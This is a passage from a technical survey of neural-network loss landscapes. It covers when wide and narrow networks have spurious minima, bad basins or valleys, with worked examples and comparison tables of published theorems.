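These are the rows of a Vandermonde matrix multiplied by non-zero numbers. Since the s_i are distinct, the n vectors are independent, so they cannot all lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions.

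Some condition on the activation is necessary, since the quadratic activation limits the rank of Φ to d(d + 1)/2 at any width. Li and colleagues list the sigmoid among the activations that meet their condition, but it doesn't, because its second derivative at zero is 0. With inputs −1, 0 and 1 and no biases, σ(−w) + σ(w) = 2σ(0) for every w, so the feature matrix has rank at most 2 at any width. The theorem still covers the sigmoid because of the last step of its proof.

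The first two steps together give Property PT. An arbitrarily small perturbation of any point can make the hidden weights full rank, and from the perturbed point there is a path along which the loss strictly decreases to zero.

The third step derives the absence of bad basins from Property PT. If there were a bad basin, it could be surrounded, at a small fixed distance, by a wall on which every point has a higher loss than the basin's lowest point. Because the wall is compact, the lowest loss on it is also strictly higher than the loss at that point. A small enough perturbation of the lowest point therefore keeps the loss below every value on the wall. The strictly decreasing path from the perturbed point would have to cross the wall to reach a global minimum, which is impossible because the loss cannot rise along the path. This contradiction rules out bad basins, but not flat spurious minima,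 which need not have such a wall.

The last step extends the result to every continuous activation. Analytic functions can approximate any continuous function uniformly on bounded intervals, and adding a small multiple of sin z + cos z makes the required derivatives at zero non-zero. Replacing σ with such approximations σ_k gives losses ℓ_k that converge to the original loss ℓ uniformly on every bounded set of weights. If ℓ had a bad basin, its wall would be higher than its floor by a positive amount, and some point elsewhere would be lower than the floor by a positive amount. For large k, ℓ_k is close enough to ℓ that both gaps remain, so ℓ_k would also have a bad basin inside the same wall, which is impossible by the third step.

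Property PT can fail in this limit. If every neuron of a ReLU network has a negative pre-activation on every sample, small changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged, so no path along which the loss strictly decreases starts nearby.

For deeper networks, the second step shows layer by layer that, for almost all weights, each layer keeps the samples distinct. Li and colleagues also allow the wide layer to come earlier, if the layer widths do not increase after it and the later activations are monotone. They note that the widest layer of VGG, an image-recognition network, has roughly 3 million neurons, more than the 1.2 million training images of the ImageNet competition. The width condition is therefore realistic for some networks in use, unlike the much larger widths that most convergence proofs require.

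### From basins to valleys

The absence of bad basins is a weaker statement than it may seem, because a basin has to be bounded. When m > n, the matrix Φ has more columns than rows, so some non-zero vector u satisfies Φu = 0. Moving the outer weights along u changes neither the outputs nor the loss, and this line eventually leaves every bounded set, so no bounded set can have strictly higher loss all around it. For m > n, this proves the theorem's conclusion for any activation and any data, and the same argument applies to the last hidden layer of a deep network. The argument does not exclude an unbounded valley with barriers on its sides, so the main question is whether wide networks have spurious valleys.

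Sun and colleagues credit Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna with proving that in networks with one hidden layer and low "intrinsic dimension", every starting point has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never increases. The intrinsic dimension is the dimension of the space that all possible feature vectors span, and it is low enough if it is at most the width m. On n samples it is at most n, so the condition holds whenever m ≥ n. In this case, the path can be built in three stages.

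1. If the feature vectors of the neurons with non-zero outer weights are linearly dependent, shift the outer weights along the dependence, which leaves the outputs unchanged, until one of them reaches zero. Repeat until the remaining feature vectors are independent.
2. A neuron with outer weight zero has no influence on the output, so its hidden weights can move freely. Move such neurons one at a time to places where their feature vectors are independent of those already in use. Stop when there are n independent vectors or when no further independent vector exists.
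3. The feature vectors now span every output that the network can produce on the samples. Hold the hidden weights fixed and move the outer weights in a straight line to their best values.

The loss is constant in the first two stages. It cannot rise in the third, because it is convex in the outer weights and the line ends at its minimum. Since every point has such a path, every connected component of every sublevel set contains a global minimum.

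These moves also lead out of the spurious minimum in the three-sample example. At that minimum, all neurons have the same feature vector, so the first stage can transfer the entire output to one neuron while the loss stays at 3. Two of the other neurons can then move until the three feature vectors are independent. Changing the outer weights then lowers the loss from 3 to 0.

With m ≥ 2n, the sublevel sets are also connected. Any two points with loss at most c can each be reduced to at most n active neurons. The two active groups can then be placed on different neurons, because an idle neuron can copy the hidden weights of an active one and take over its outer weight. Next, the first point's idle neurons take the hidden weights of the second point's active neurons. The outer weights then move in a straight line from the first solution to the second, and by convexity the loss stays at or below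 c. The quadratic neuron shows that m ≥ n is not enough. With one sample and one neuron, the set where (1 − v w²)² is at most ½ has a piece with w > 0 and another with w < 0, and adding a second neuron connects them.

### Valleys in deeper networks

The three-stage argument does not apply directly to deep networks, because the feature vectors available to the last hidden layer depend on the weights of the earlier layers. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks*, proved a theorem for deep networks. They imposed stronger conditions on the activation than Li and colleagues did, but allowed more freedom in the connections.

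| | Li and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | Bad basins | Valleys in which the loss cannot come arbitrarily close to zero |
| Activation | Any continuous function | Analytic and strictly increasing, and either softplus or bounded with limit 0 at −∞, such as sigmoid |
| Width | At least n neurons in the last hidden layer | At least n hidden neurons, in any layers, with direct connections to the output |
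| Connections | Fully connected | Also convolutional, with a further condition for softplus |
| Inputs | One coordinate differs between all samples | Distinct samples, or distinct input patches in convolutional networks |
| Loss | Convex in the output | Cross-entropy, with an extension to other convex losses |

ReLU and swish meet the activation conditions in the first column but not in the second. The width condition in the second column is easier to satisfy, because earlier layers can supply the connections that a narrow last layer lacks. Neither theorem rules out flat spurious minima.

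The two proofs share the full-rank idea but use it differently. Nguyen and colleagues define a valley as a connected piece of the set where the loss is strictly below a level α. Such a piece is open, so it has positive measure and must contain a point with a full-rank feature matrix. From there, the outer weights can move in a straight line to weights with arbitrarily small loss. Because the loss is convex in the outer weights, it stays below α along the line, so the line stays inside the same piece. The result is stated in terms of arbitrarily small loss because cross-entropy can approach zero but never reach it. Once the average cross-entropy falls below log(2)/n, the network classifies every training sample correctly.

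Nguyen and colleagues describe their result as a path from every point along which the loss never increases, but their proof establishes something slightly weaker. If the feature matrix at the starting point lacks full rank, the loss may rise at first, though the rise can be made arbitrarily small.

The straight-line move in the proof also amounts to a training method that draws the hidden weights at random and then solves a linear system for the outer ones. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, this method overfitted and did significantly worse on new data than stochastic gradient descent, which also reached zero training error. Training need not follow paths like those used to prove that the landscape is benign.

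Nguyen's later paper on sublevel sets covers other activations. As Sun and colleagues state the result, the last hidden layer must have at least n neurons, and the activation must be strictly monotone, take every real value, and not equal a weighted sum of shifted copies of itself. Leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative arguments, meets the conditions on the activation, but sigmoid and softplus do not. Sun and colleagues leave open whether a single theorem could cover both this result and the one on basins for all continuous activations.

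Recent overviews emphasise connectivity more than individual minima. *Model Merging* (2026) cites Freeman and Bruna's proof that the sublevel sets of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks become connected asymptotically, but cautions that this is not a general theorem for deep networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls "local optima" a misnomer for the solutions that training finds, because low-loss paths connect them.

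The evidence for such paths in deep networks is mainly experimental. Garipov and colleagues trained a 164-layer image-recognition network several times from independent random starts. In the plane through three of the solutions, barriers of higher loss separated them. They then joined two solutions by a curve with one adjustable control point and trained that point to minimise the average loss along the curve. The loss was almost constant along the resulting path. Because the path connects two solutions that training had already found, it does not show whether spurious minima or valleys exist where training did not reach.

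## Narrow networks with spurious minima

The theorem that wide networks have no bad basins no longer holds if the network has one neuron fewer than the theorem requires. Li and colleagues proved that for any n distinct scalar inputs, there are n labels and a network with n − 1 hidden neurons whose loss has a strict spurious minimum, and therefore a bad basin. Both the labels and the activation are chosen to suit the inputs.

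### The construction with n − 1 neurons

The construction is easiest to follow with the help of one function of a single neuron's weights. Take a critical point with outputs f and residuals e_i = f(x_i) − y_i, and define

h(w) = Σ_i e_i σ(w·x_i).

This is the inner product of the residual with the feature vector that a neuron would have if its hidden weights were w. The derivative of the loss with respect to v_j is h(w_j), and the derivative with respect to w_j is v_j ∇h(w_j). At a critical point, h is therefore zero at every w_j, and ∇h is zero there too unless v_j = 0. If the weights now move to (w′, v′) and the outputs to f′, expanding the square gives

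new loss = old loss + ½‖f′ − f‖² + Σ_j v′_j h(w′_j).

The middle term is never negative. So if every outer weight is positive and h has a local minimum with value zero at every w_j, no nearby point has a lower loss.

Li and colleagues arrange this in three steps.

1. Choose generic hidden weights w_1, …, w_{n−1} and the values of σ at the n(n − 1) points w_j x_i. The n − 1 feature vectors then span a hyperplane in n-dimensional space. Let a be a vector perpendicular to it, with no zero entries.
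2. Choose the slopes of σ at the same points so that Σ_i a_i x_i σ′(w_j x_i) = 0 for every j, and the curvatures so that a_i σ″(w_j x_i) > 0 for every i and j.
3. Choose positive outer weights, compute the outputs f, and set the labels to y = f − a.

The residual is then a. The first step makes h zero at every w_j, and the second makes its slope zero and its curvature positive there. Any small change to the hidden weights therefore makes the last sum in the loss formula positive. Changing only the outer weights alters the outputs, because the feature vectors are independent, and so makes the middle term positive. The minimum is therefore strict. Li and colleagues note that σ can still be monotone, since the conditions restrict it only near finitely many points.

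The proof does not explain why the minimum is not global, but a short argument does. Suppose the labels are f − ta for a large number t, which leaves all the conditions on h intact. The loss at the minimum is then ½t²‖a‖². Moving one neuron to nearby hidden weights w′ where h is positive gives it a feature vector z with a·z > 0. If its outer weight is −tc, with c small and positive, and all other outer weights are zero, then for large t the loss is close to ½t²‖a − cz‖², which is below ½t²‖a‖².

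### A swish neuron with a strict spurious minimum

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with swish, a standard activation. Their example uses a single neuron without a bias, f(x) = v σ(wx), and three training samples. The intended minimum is (w, v) = (1, 1).

| Input | Output at (1, 1) | Entry of a | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0525 | 1 | −99.9475 |
| 2 | 1.7616 | 0.0294 | −1.1766 |
| 3 | 2.8577 | −0.0365 | 6.5060 |

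The labels are the outputs minus 100a, so the residual is 100a. Swish curves upwards at 0.1 and 2 and downwards at 3, which matches the signs of a. With this residual, h has value 0, slope 0 and second derivative 2.15 at w = 1, up to rounding.

The minimum at (1, 1) is spurious because the loss there is about 5,011, whereas the loss at (w, v) = (−12.78, 359) is about 22. The outputs at the second point are about −99.97, 0 and 0, which fit the one large label and miss the two small ones.

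This example has one neuron, whereas the theorem would use two for three samples. It also has only two weights, so it is not overparameterised.

### How far the theorem reaches

The condition on the labels is less restrictive here than in the flat counterexamples for wide networks. The minimum is strict, so it persists under small changes to the labels, and the set of suitable labels therefore has positive measure.

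The restriction to scalar inputs is a more serious limitation. With d = 1, the threshold n/d equals n, so no width satisfies n/d ≤ m < n. The n − 1 neurons have n − 1 hidden weights, one fewer than the number of samples. For larger d the range is wide, running from 25 to 999 neurons with 1,000 samples and 40 input dimensions.

Placing the scalar inputs on a line in d-dimensional space formally extends the construction to any d. But such inputs are not generic, and the minimum becomes flat because moving a hidden weight vector perpendicular to the line does not change the loss.

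### Duplicating a neuron

A more useful way to reach larger networks is to start from a small one and duplicate a neuron. Several copies replace a neuron that has hidden weights w and outer weight v. The copies keep w and have outer weights λ_1 v, λ_2 v and so on, where the coefficients λ add up to 1. The outputs and the loss stay the same. The gradient also stays at zero, because h and its slope are zero at w. One critical point of the small network thus becomes a flat set of critical points of the larger one, called a plateau. Fukumizu and Amari analysed this construction in 2000.

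Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, work out which points of the plateau are local minima. They assume a twice continuously differentiable activation and squared loss. The answer depends on a d by d matrix for the duplicated neuron, the inner Hessian:

H = v Σ_i e_i σ″(w·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ.

This is v times the matrix of second derivatives of h. If the original point is a local minimum with positive loss, the following holds.

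| Inner Hessian | Which plateau points are local minima |
|---|---|
| Positive definite | Those with all coefficients positive |
| Negative definite | Those with one positive coefficient and all others negative |
| Indefinite | None |

The swish neuron's inner Hessian is 2.15, which is positive. Splitting the neuron into two copies with outer weights ½ and ½ gives a local minimum of the two-neuron network, still with loss 5,011. Raising one hidden weight by δ and lowering the other by δ leaves the outputs unchanged to first order and raises the loss by about 1.07δ². With outer weights 2 and −1, the point is not a minimum, because raising the first hidden weight by δ and the second by 2δ also leaves the outputs unchanged to first order but lowers the loss by about 2.15δ².

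The plateau in this example is the line of outer weights (λ, 1 − λ). Its points are local minima only when λ is strictly between 0 and 1. One can therefore move along the line at constant loss until λ exceeds 1, and then descend. Duplication keeps the spurious minimum but adds this path out of it, which is how wide networks can have spurious minima without bad basins.

The theorems are less complete when the inner Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. If this Hessian is nonzero, a plateau point can be a minimum only if its coefficients have one of the two sign patterns in the table. With two copies, this condition excludes only the points where a coefficient is zero, but with three it excludes a region of positive measure, including the points with two positive coefficients and one negative. If small changes to the neuron's hidden weights do not change its outputs on the samples, every point of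 the plateau is a local minimum.

Splitting a saddle gives only saddles. Ding and colleagues use "saddle" for every critical point that is not a local minimum, relying on a lemma that the loss has no local maxima except where it is constant. The quadratic neuron from earlier contradicts this lemma, since (v, w) = (1, 0) is a local maximum of (1 − v w²)² and the loss is not constant around it. "Saddle" in these theorems therefore has to mean a critical point that is not a local minimum.

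### Smooth activations between n/d and n neurons

Duplication also produces spurious minima for some networks in the range n/d ≤ m < n. It is enough to find a one-neuron network whose function h has zero value, zero gradient and a positive definite Hessian at w. If the Hessian is set to the identity, these conditions become linear equations in the residuals e_i: one for the value, d for the gradient and d(d + 1)/2 for the Hessian, or (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 in total.

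For sigmoid, softplus and swish, the equations are independent for generic inputs if n is at least this total, so suitable residuals exist. Scaling up the residuals, as before, makes the minimum spurious. Splitting the neuron then gives a spurious minimum at every larger width, and the minimum persists under small changes to the labels. The swish example, with d = 1 and three samples, is the smallest case. A bias acts as one more input coordinate, so networks with biases require six samples for one-dimensional inputs, which agrees with the condition n > 5 in the 2019 theorem on sigmoid networks.

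This condition on n and d is the same as in the counterexample for wide networks with smooth activations. It holds for n = 1,000 and d = 40, so in that case spurious minima exist at every width from 25 to 999 for a set of labels with positive measure. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so it does not settle the case of n = 1,000 and d = 100.

All of these minima are flat in the larger network. A strict minimum would require h to have separate minima at m different hidden weight vectors, all with value zero. Since h has only n coefficients and their common scale does not matter, counting equations suggests that this is possible only for m < n, but the count does not prove that the minima exist. No theorem from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle whether smooth networks in this range have strict spurious minima or bad basins for generic inputs.

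### ReLU and other activations with a straight piece

For ReLU, even the narrowest overparameterised network can have a huge number of spurious minima. Let the n = d inputs be the unit vectors along the coordinate axes, with all labels equal to 1, and train one neuron with outer weight 1. It has one hidden weight per sample, so m = n/d. The loss is

½ Σ_i (1 − max(0, w_i))², with i running from 1 to d.

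At a local minimum, each coordinate is either at w_i = 1, where it adds nothing to the loss, or below zero, where it adds ½ and the loss is flat in that coordinate. The local minima therefore form 2^d groups, and all but one are spurious. Gradient descent with small steps from a random symmetric start reaches the global minimum only if every coordinate starts positive, which has probability 2^(−d), or about one in a thousand for d = 10.

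In *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks Part 1*, Liu (2020) illustrates a general theorem with the two-dimensional case. The samples divide the space of hidden weights into cells, and within a cell each neuron is active on a fixed set of samples. The outputs are then linear in the products R_j = v_j w_j, so a convex loss is convex in these products. Every local minimum in the interior of a cell is therefore the lowest point in that cell, although another cell may contain a lower point.

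For squared loss, Liu also gives the location of these minima. Let A be the n by md matrix whose block (i, j) is x_iᵀ if neuron j is active on sample i and zero otherwise, and let A⁺ be its pseudoinverse. The candidates are R = A⁺y + (I − A⁺A)c for any vector c, and their mean squared error is ‖AA⁺y − y‖²/n. A candidate is a real minimum only if the corresponding weights lie in the cell. The error is zero if A has rank n, so bad minima of this kind can occur only in cells where the rank is lower. (If a penalty on large weights is added to the loss, almost every cell contains either a spurious or a global minimum, according to *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025).)

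Exponentially many minima can also occur with activations other than ReLU. Auer and colleagues proved in 1996 that, for suitably chosen data, the number of local minima for a single sigmoid neuron can grow exponentially with d. Safran and Shamir cite this among the results showing how easily finite datasets produce bad minima. However, a single neuron has few weights, and a result for specially constructed data is weak evidence about typical data.

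Other theorems cover almost all data. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie proved that, for networks with one hidden layer of at least two neurons and a leaky-ReLU-type activation, the squared loss has spurious minima whenever no affine function fits the data exactly. Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, extended this to any depth, general differentiable losses and every continuous non-polynomial activation that is affine and non-constant on some interval. Their result requires at least two neurons in each hidden layer and biases in all layers.

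The local minima come from the best affine fit, as in the ReLU counterexamples for wide networks. It is harder to show that some other weights achieve a lower loss, even in a network too small to fit the data. Earlier proofs constructed such weights explicitly. Christof and Kowalczyk instead derive the existence of these weights from the universal approximation theorem, which states that sufficiently wide networks can approximate any continuous function.

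With one hidden layer and squared loss, one neuron operating on the straight piece of its activation function can produce the best affine fit, together with the output bias. Adding a second neuron with a small outer weight v changes the loss, to first order, by v times the inner product of the residual with that neuron's outputs. If the inner product is non-zero for some hidden weights and bias, the right sign of v lowers the loss. If it were zero for all of them, the residual would be orthogonal to every function that a network of any width can compute. By universal approximation, the residual would then be zero, contrary to the assumption that no affine function fits the data.

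In a network with p parameters and d inputs, the resulting sets of minima have dimension at least p − d − 1. If the activation has a constant piece, as ReLU does, and the labels are not all equal, there is also a set of dimension at least p − 1, even with a single neuron. For example, a network with 100 inputs and 10 ReLU neurons, with biases in both layers, has p = 1,021. If every neuron outputs zero on every sample, the hidden weights and biases can all change slightly and the outer weights can take any values without changing the loss. Only the output bias has to stay at its best value, so this set has 1,020 dimensions. The set of minima on ReLU's sloping piece has at least 920 dimensions and the same loss as linear regression.

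If the activation has a linear piece with nonzero slope, networks of width between n/d and n have spurious minima for every dataset that no affine function fits, whatever the input dimension.

| Construction | Activation | Data | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Chosen to suit the inputs | Any distinct scalar inputs, chosen labels | n − 1 |
| Splitting one neuron | Sigmoid, softplus, swish | Generic inputs with n ≥ (d + 1)(d + 2)/2, a positive measure of labels | Any |
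| Auer and colleagues | Sigmoid | Chosen | 1 |
| Yun and colleagues | Leaky-ReLU type | All data that no affine function fits | 2 or more |
| Christof and Kowalczyk | Any non-polynomial with a sloping straight piece | All data that no affine function fits | 2 or more in each hidden layer |

### Expected loss under a planted ReLU network

Spurious minima can occur even when nobody can choose awkward labels or inputs, because a planted network generates the labels and the loss is an average over Gaussian inputs. Safran and Shamir proved this for planted networks with r mutually orthogonal weight vectors of length 1 and all outer weights fixed at 1. Their theorem covers trained networks with m = r neurons for r from 6 to 20, and with one extra neuron, m = r + 1, for r = 8 and for r from 10 to 19.

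The proof starts from numerical experiments because no formula for the critical points is available. Gradient descent supplies a candidate where the gradient is nearly zero and the loss is clearly positive. Let ε be a bound on the gradient there, μ the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, and B a bound on third derivatives nearby. On a sphere of radius t around the candidate, the loss exceeds its value at the centre by at least

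t(μt/2 − Bt²/6 − ε).

If this is positive for some small t, the lowest point in the ball lies strictly inside it and is a local minimum. A bound on how fast the loss can change then shows that the loss stays above zero throughout the ball. Safran and Shamir checked the inequalities by computer, using arithmetic with guaranteed precision. In every case they verified, the minimum was within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the candidate.

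The result extends to any input dimension d > r, because padding the weight vectors with zeros preserves the minimum. It also holds for most planted networks in high dimensions, where random Gaussian weight vectors are almost orthogonal and almost equal in length. The loss therefore differs only slightly from the one in the theorem. The probability of an exception shrinks exponentially with d.

An analysis from April 2026, *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, organises these minima into families. It uses the fact that the expected loss depends on the weights only through lengths and angles. For two weight vectors w and u at angle θ, the average product of the neurons' outputs is

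‖w‖ ‖u‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π.

The families differ in the number k of trained neurons that point away from the planted vectors they would otherwise match. The remaining neurons adjust to offset the resulting error, which brings the gradient to zero and keeps the reversed neurons from turning back. Each k has its own loss level, so training runs end at a few separate values. In simulations with 196 to 784 input dimensions, random variation in the planted weights blurred the levels without moving their centres. The classification assumes a block pattern in the inner products and relies on numerical solutions, so it does not prove that the list of families is complete.

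For a planted network with 17 neurons, 10,000 random starts at each width ended as follows.

| Reversed neurons k | 17 trained neurons | 18 trained neurons | 19 trained neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One extra neuron eliminates the family with k = 1, but some families with more reversed neurons persist. Some of the surviving minima are new configurations that use the extra neuron, so they do not come from adding an idle neuron to a minimum of the smaller network. The size of the gain from a second extra neuron is uncertain, because another table in the same paper, which compares training methods, gives a success rate of 77.50% for plain gradient descent at 19 neurons, not 99.63%.

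A fixed number of extra neurons also helps less as the planted network grows. With one extra neuron, the share of runs that reached the global minimum fell from 99.74% for r = 8 to 44.24% for r = 19. With no extra neurons, it fell from 86.09% to 7.38%. Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima with two or more extra neurons in their own runs, which went up to 20 trained neurons. They conjectured that enough extra neurons would remove all spurious minima.

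For orthogonal planted vectors, duplication helps explain the benefit of an extra neuron. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir showed in 2021 that splitting a neuron at a spurious minimum can create a direction of negative curvature, which turns the minimum into a saddle. Consistent with this, training in the 2026 simulations returned to the spurious minimum after a small random disturbance when m = r, but moved away from it when the network had an extra neuron.

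Other planted networks can have spurious minima at every width. Zimmermann and colleagues show this with a planted network that has three weight vectors in the plane, at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. With three trained neurons, the loss has a strict spurious minimum, which they prove by showing that the loss is strongly convex on a small box around a candidate point where the gradient is nearly zero. One of the trained neurons has positive curvature in the sense of the inner Hessian, so splitting it into copies with positive coefficients gives a flat spurious minimum at every larger width. Whether an extra neuron removes a spurious minimum thus depends on the curvature at the neurons that it could duplicate. Zimmermann and colleagues leave open whether spurious minima at large widths must contain neurons that point in the same direction.

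## Narrow networks without spurious minima

Every positive global result for narrow networks restricts something that the counterexamples leave unrestricted, such as the activation, the loss or the data. In the best-known one, Soltanolkotabi and colleagues use a quadratic activation and squared loss, fix the outer weights and train only the hidden ones. If at least d of the fixed weights are positive and at least d are negative, which requires at least 2d neurons, every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict for any inputs and labels.

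With 1,000 samples and 100 input dimensions, 200 neurons with a total of 20,000 hidden weights are enough. A wide network has five times as many neurons.

### The proof for quadratic networks

The output of a quadratic network depends on the weights only through one symmetric d by d matrix:

f(x) = Σ_j v_j (w_j·x)² = xᵀAx, with A = Σ_j v_j w_j w_jᵀ.

The squared loss is convex in A, so spurious minima can only come from the way in which the weights produce A. Let e_i = f(x_i) − y_i be the residuals again, and define

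S = Σ_i e_i x_i x_iᵀ.

This is the gradient of the loss with respect to A. If S = 0, no other A gives a lower loss, and the weights are a global minimum.

The gradient with respect to w_j is 2v_j S w_j. At a critical point, S w_j is therefore zero for every neuron with a non-zero outer weight. If these vectors w_j span the whole input space, S is zero and the point is a global minimum.

Otherwise they span fewer than d dimensions. At least d of them belong to neurons with positive outer weights, so those vectors are linearly dependent. Hence there are coefficients a_j, not all zero and non-zero only for positive neurons, with Σ_j v_j a_j w_j = 0. Take any vector b and change each w_j to w_j + t a_j b. The terms proportional to t cancel, and A becomes

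A + t² c b bᵀ, with c = Σ_j v_j a_j² > 0.

The loss changes by t² c bᵀSb plus a term of order t⁴. The same move on the negative neurons has a negative c. If S is not zero, some b makes bᵀSb non-zero, so moving either the positive or the negative neurons lowers the loss for small t, and the point is a saddle with a direction of negative curvature.

This proof does not depend on the data. Its key assumption is that each sign is available d times, which lets a rank-deficient network always correct A in whichever direction the residuals require.

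### Fixed and trained outer weights

The smallest case has d = 1 and two neurons with outer weights +1 and −1. For the sample x = 1 with label y = 1, the loss without the factor ½ is

(1 − w_1² + w_2²)².

The critical points are the hyperbola w_1² − w_2² = 1, where the loss is 0, and the origin, where it is 1. The loss falls to 0.99² ≈ 0.98 at (0.1, 0) and rises to 1.01² ≈ 1.02 at (0, 0.1), so the origin is a saddle. If the label is −1, the same holds with w_1 and w_2 swapped.

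The single neuron with a trained outer weight got stuck at w = 0 and v < 0 because it could only lower the output, while fitting the label required raising it. With fixed outer weights of both signs, at least one neuron can always move the output in the required direction. Fixing the outer weights is not enough without both signs, as the single neuron with v fixed at −1 showed.

Any local minimum of the full loss is also a local minimum over the inner weights when the outer weights are fixed at their values at that point. The theorem therefore implies that, when both layers are trained, the loss has no spurious minima in the region where at least d outer weights are positive and at least d are negative. This result is local, and spurious minima exist outside the region. If the signs of the outer weights are chosen by fair coin tosses, a network with 200 neurons and 100 input dimensions falls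 in the region only about 6% of the time, because exactly 100 of the weights must be positive. With 300 neurons, it almost always does.

Gradient methods can reach the minima outside this region. In *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025) show that gradient flow on both layers keeps v_j² − ½‖w_j‖² constant for every quadratic neuron. If this quantity is positive at the start, v_j cannot reach zero, so it keeps its sign. For the single neuron with label 1, the quantity is 0.875 at the starting point (v, w) = (−1, 0.5), and the flow ends near (−0.94, 0) with loss 1. Arjevani and colleagues prove that, for every even-power activation, gradient flow fails in this way from an open set of starting points at arbitrarily large widths.

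They also prove that with both layers trained and m ≥ d, a quadratic network has no spurious valleys for any smooth loss that is convex in A. The proof joins two matrices by a straight line and lifts the line to a path of weights. This is possible if the matrices along the line have distinct eigenvalues, as they do for almost every line. In the running example, 100 neurons are enough, whereas the three-stage argument for wide networks would require 1,000. With fewer than d neurons, some convex losses do have spurious valleys. The way out of the minimum near (−0.94, 0) is along the flat line w = 0, which gradient flow cannot follow because the gradient there is zero.

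### When the global minimum is zero

The absence of spurious minima does not determine the loss at the global minimum. At a global minimum, S = Σ_i e_i x_i x_iᵀ = 0. For almost all inputs, the matrices x_i x_iᵀ are linearly independent if n ≤ d(d + 1)/2, so every residual e_i must be zero. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues state the condition as d ≤ n ≤ cd² for a constant c.

With d = 100, the limit is 5,050 samples. If a network of 200 neurons is trained on 1,000 samples, well below the limit, every local minimum fits the labels exactly. With 10,000 samples, every local minimum is still global, but for most labels its loss is positive because A has only 5,050 free entries, even though the network has two hidden weights per sample.

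### Fewer neurons through weight decay and planted labels

*On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation* (Du and Lee, 2018) reduces the required width by changing the objective. It sets all outer weights to 1, allows any twice differentiable convex loss, and adds weight decay, a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared hidden weights. For m ≥ d and arbitrary data, all local minima of the penalised loss are global and all saddles are strict.

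The second theorem covers networks with m < d and m(m + 1)/2 > n, which requires at least about √(2n) neurons. For n = 1,000, the minimum is 45 neurons, since 45 · 46/2 = 1,035. The objective also includes a random term, the sum of w_jᵀC w_j over the neurons, where C is a positive semidefinite matrix that can be arbitrarily small. With probability 1, this loss has no spurious minima and all its saddles are strict.

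The proof builds on an earlier result by Haeffele and colleagues that a critical point without negative curvature is a global minimum if its m weight vectors are linearly dependent. It therefore only has to exclude critical points with independent weight vectors. At such a point, all m weight vectors lie in the null space of a matrix of the form Σ_i u_i x_i x_iᵀ + λI + C, where the numbers u_i depend on the residuals. Symmetric matrices with an m-dimensional null space have m(m + 1)/2 fewer degrees of freedom than symmetric matrices in general, and the n numbers u_i add back at most n. In the example, the matrices C for which this can happen form a set of at most 5,050 − 1,035 + 1,000 = 5,015 dimensions. The space of all C has 5,050 dimensions, so a random C avoids the set, and this random perturbation is why such a small width suffices.

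The result is also weaker in that a global minimum need not fit the data. A network whose outer weights are all 1 never has a negative output, so if all labels are −1, the global minimum of the squared loss has zero output everywhere and a large error. Weight decay also prevents an exact fit. For one neuron and one sample, the regularised loss (1 − w²)² + (λ/2)w² is minimised at w² = 1 − λ/4 when λ is below 4, and the squared error there is λ²/16.

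Weight decay does not have the same effect for other activations either. For ReLU networks, *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* requires the width to exceed a count of activation patterns. This count is 4,000 for 1,000 samples in two dimensions, whereas Du and Lee's first theorem requires two quadratic neurons for the same data.

Planted labels also allow a narrower network. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues show that d neurons suffice if a planted quadratic network of full rank generates the labels and all non-zero outer weights, trained and planted, have the same sign. With only positive neurons, the move in the proof shows that bᵀSb ≥ 0 for every b at a local minimum. If A* is the matrix of the planted network, the loss equals half the inner product of A − A* with S. The part with A is zero because S w_j = 0, and the part with A* cannot be positive because A* is positive semidefinite,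 so the loss is zero. This argument uses the positive planted network in place of the negative neurons used before.

| Result | Neurons for d = 100, n = 1,000 | Outer weights | Labels | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soltanolkotabi and colleagues | 200 | Fixed, at least 100 of each sign | Any | Squared loss |
| Soltanolkotabi and colleagues | 100 | Fixed, one sign | Planted, same sign | Squared loss |
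| Du and Lee | 100 | All 1 | Any | Convex loss and weight decay |
| Du and Lee | 45 | All 1 | Any | Convex loss, weight decay and random term |
| Arjevani and colleagues (no spurious valleys) | 100 | Trained | Any | Convex loss |

### Later work on planted quadratic networks

In planted problems, a network can reach zero training loss without learning the planted function. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019), in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function*, study planted networks of full rank with all outer weights equal to 1 and no regularisation. They prove that, if the inputs come from a continuous distribution, d(d + 1)/2 samples are necessary and sufficient for every perfect fit to equal the planted function. For d = 100 this threshold is 5,050, so with n = 1,000 some global minima of the training loss have a positive expected loss.

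They also give a lower bound on the loss at saddles. Every critical point at which the hidden weights have full rank is a perfect fit, so all other critical points are rank-deficient. For Gaussian inputs, the expected squared error of a rank-deficient network is at least 2s⁴, where s is the smallest singular value of the planted weight matrix. This is because all the neurons of a rank-deficient network map some unit vector b to zero. Then bᵀ(A* − A)b is at least s², so the squared size of A* − A is at least s⁴, and the expected squared error is at least twice that squared size. Below this level, the only critical points of the expected loss are global minima. A similar bound holds for the training loss with high probability, given enough samples.

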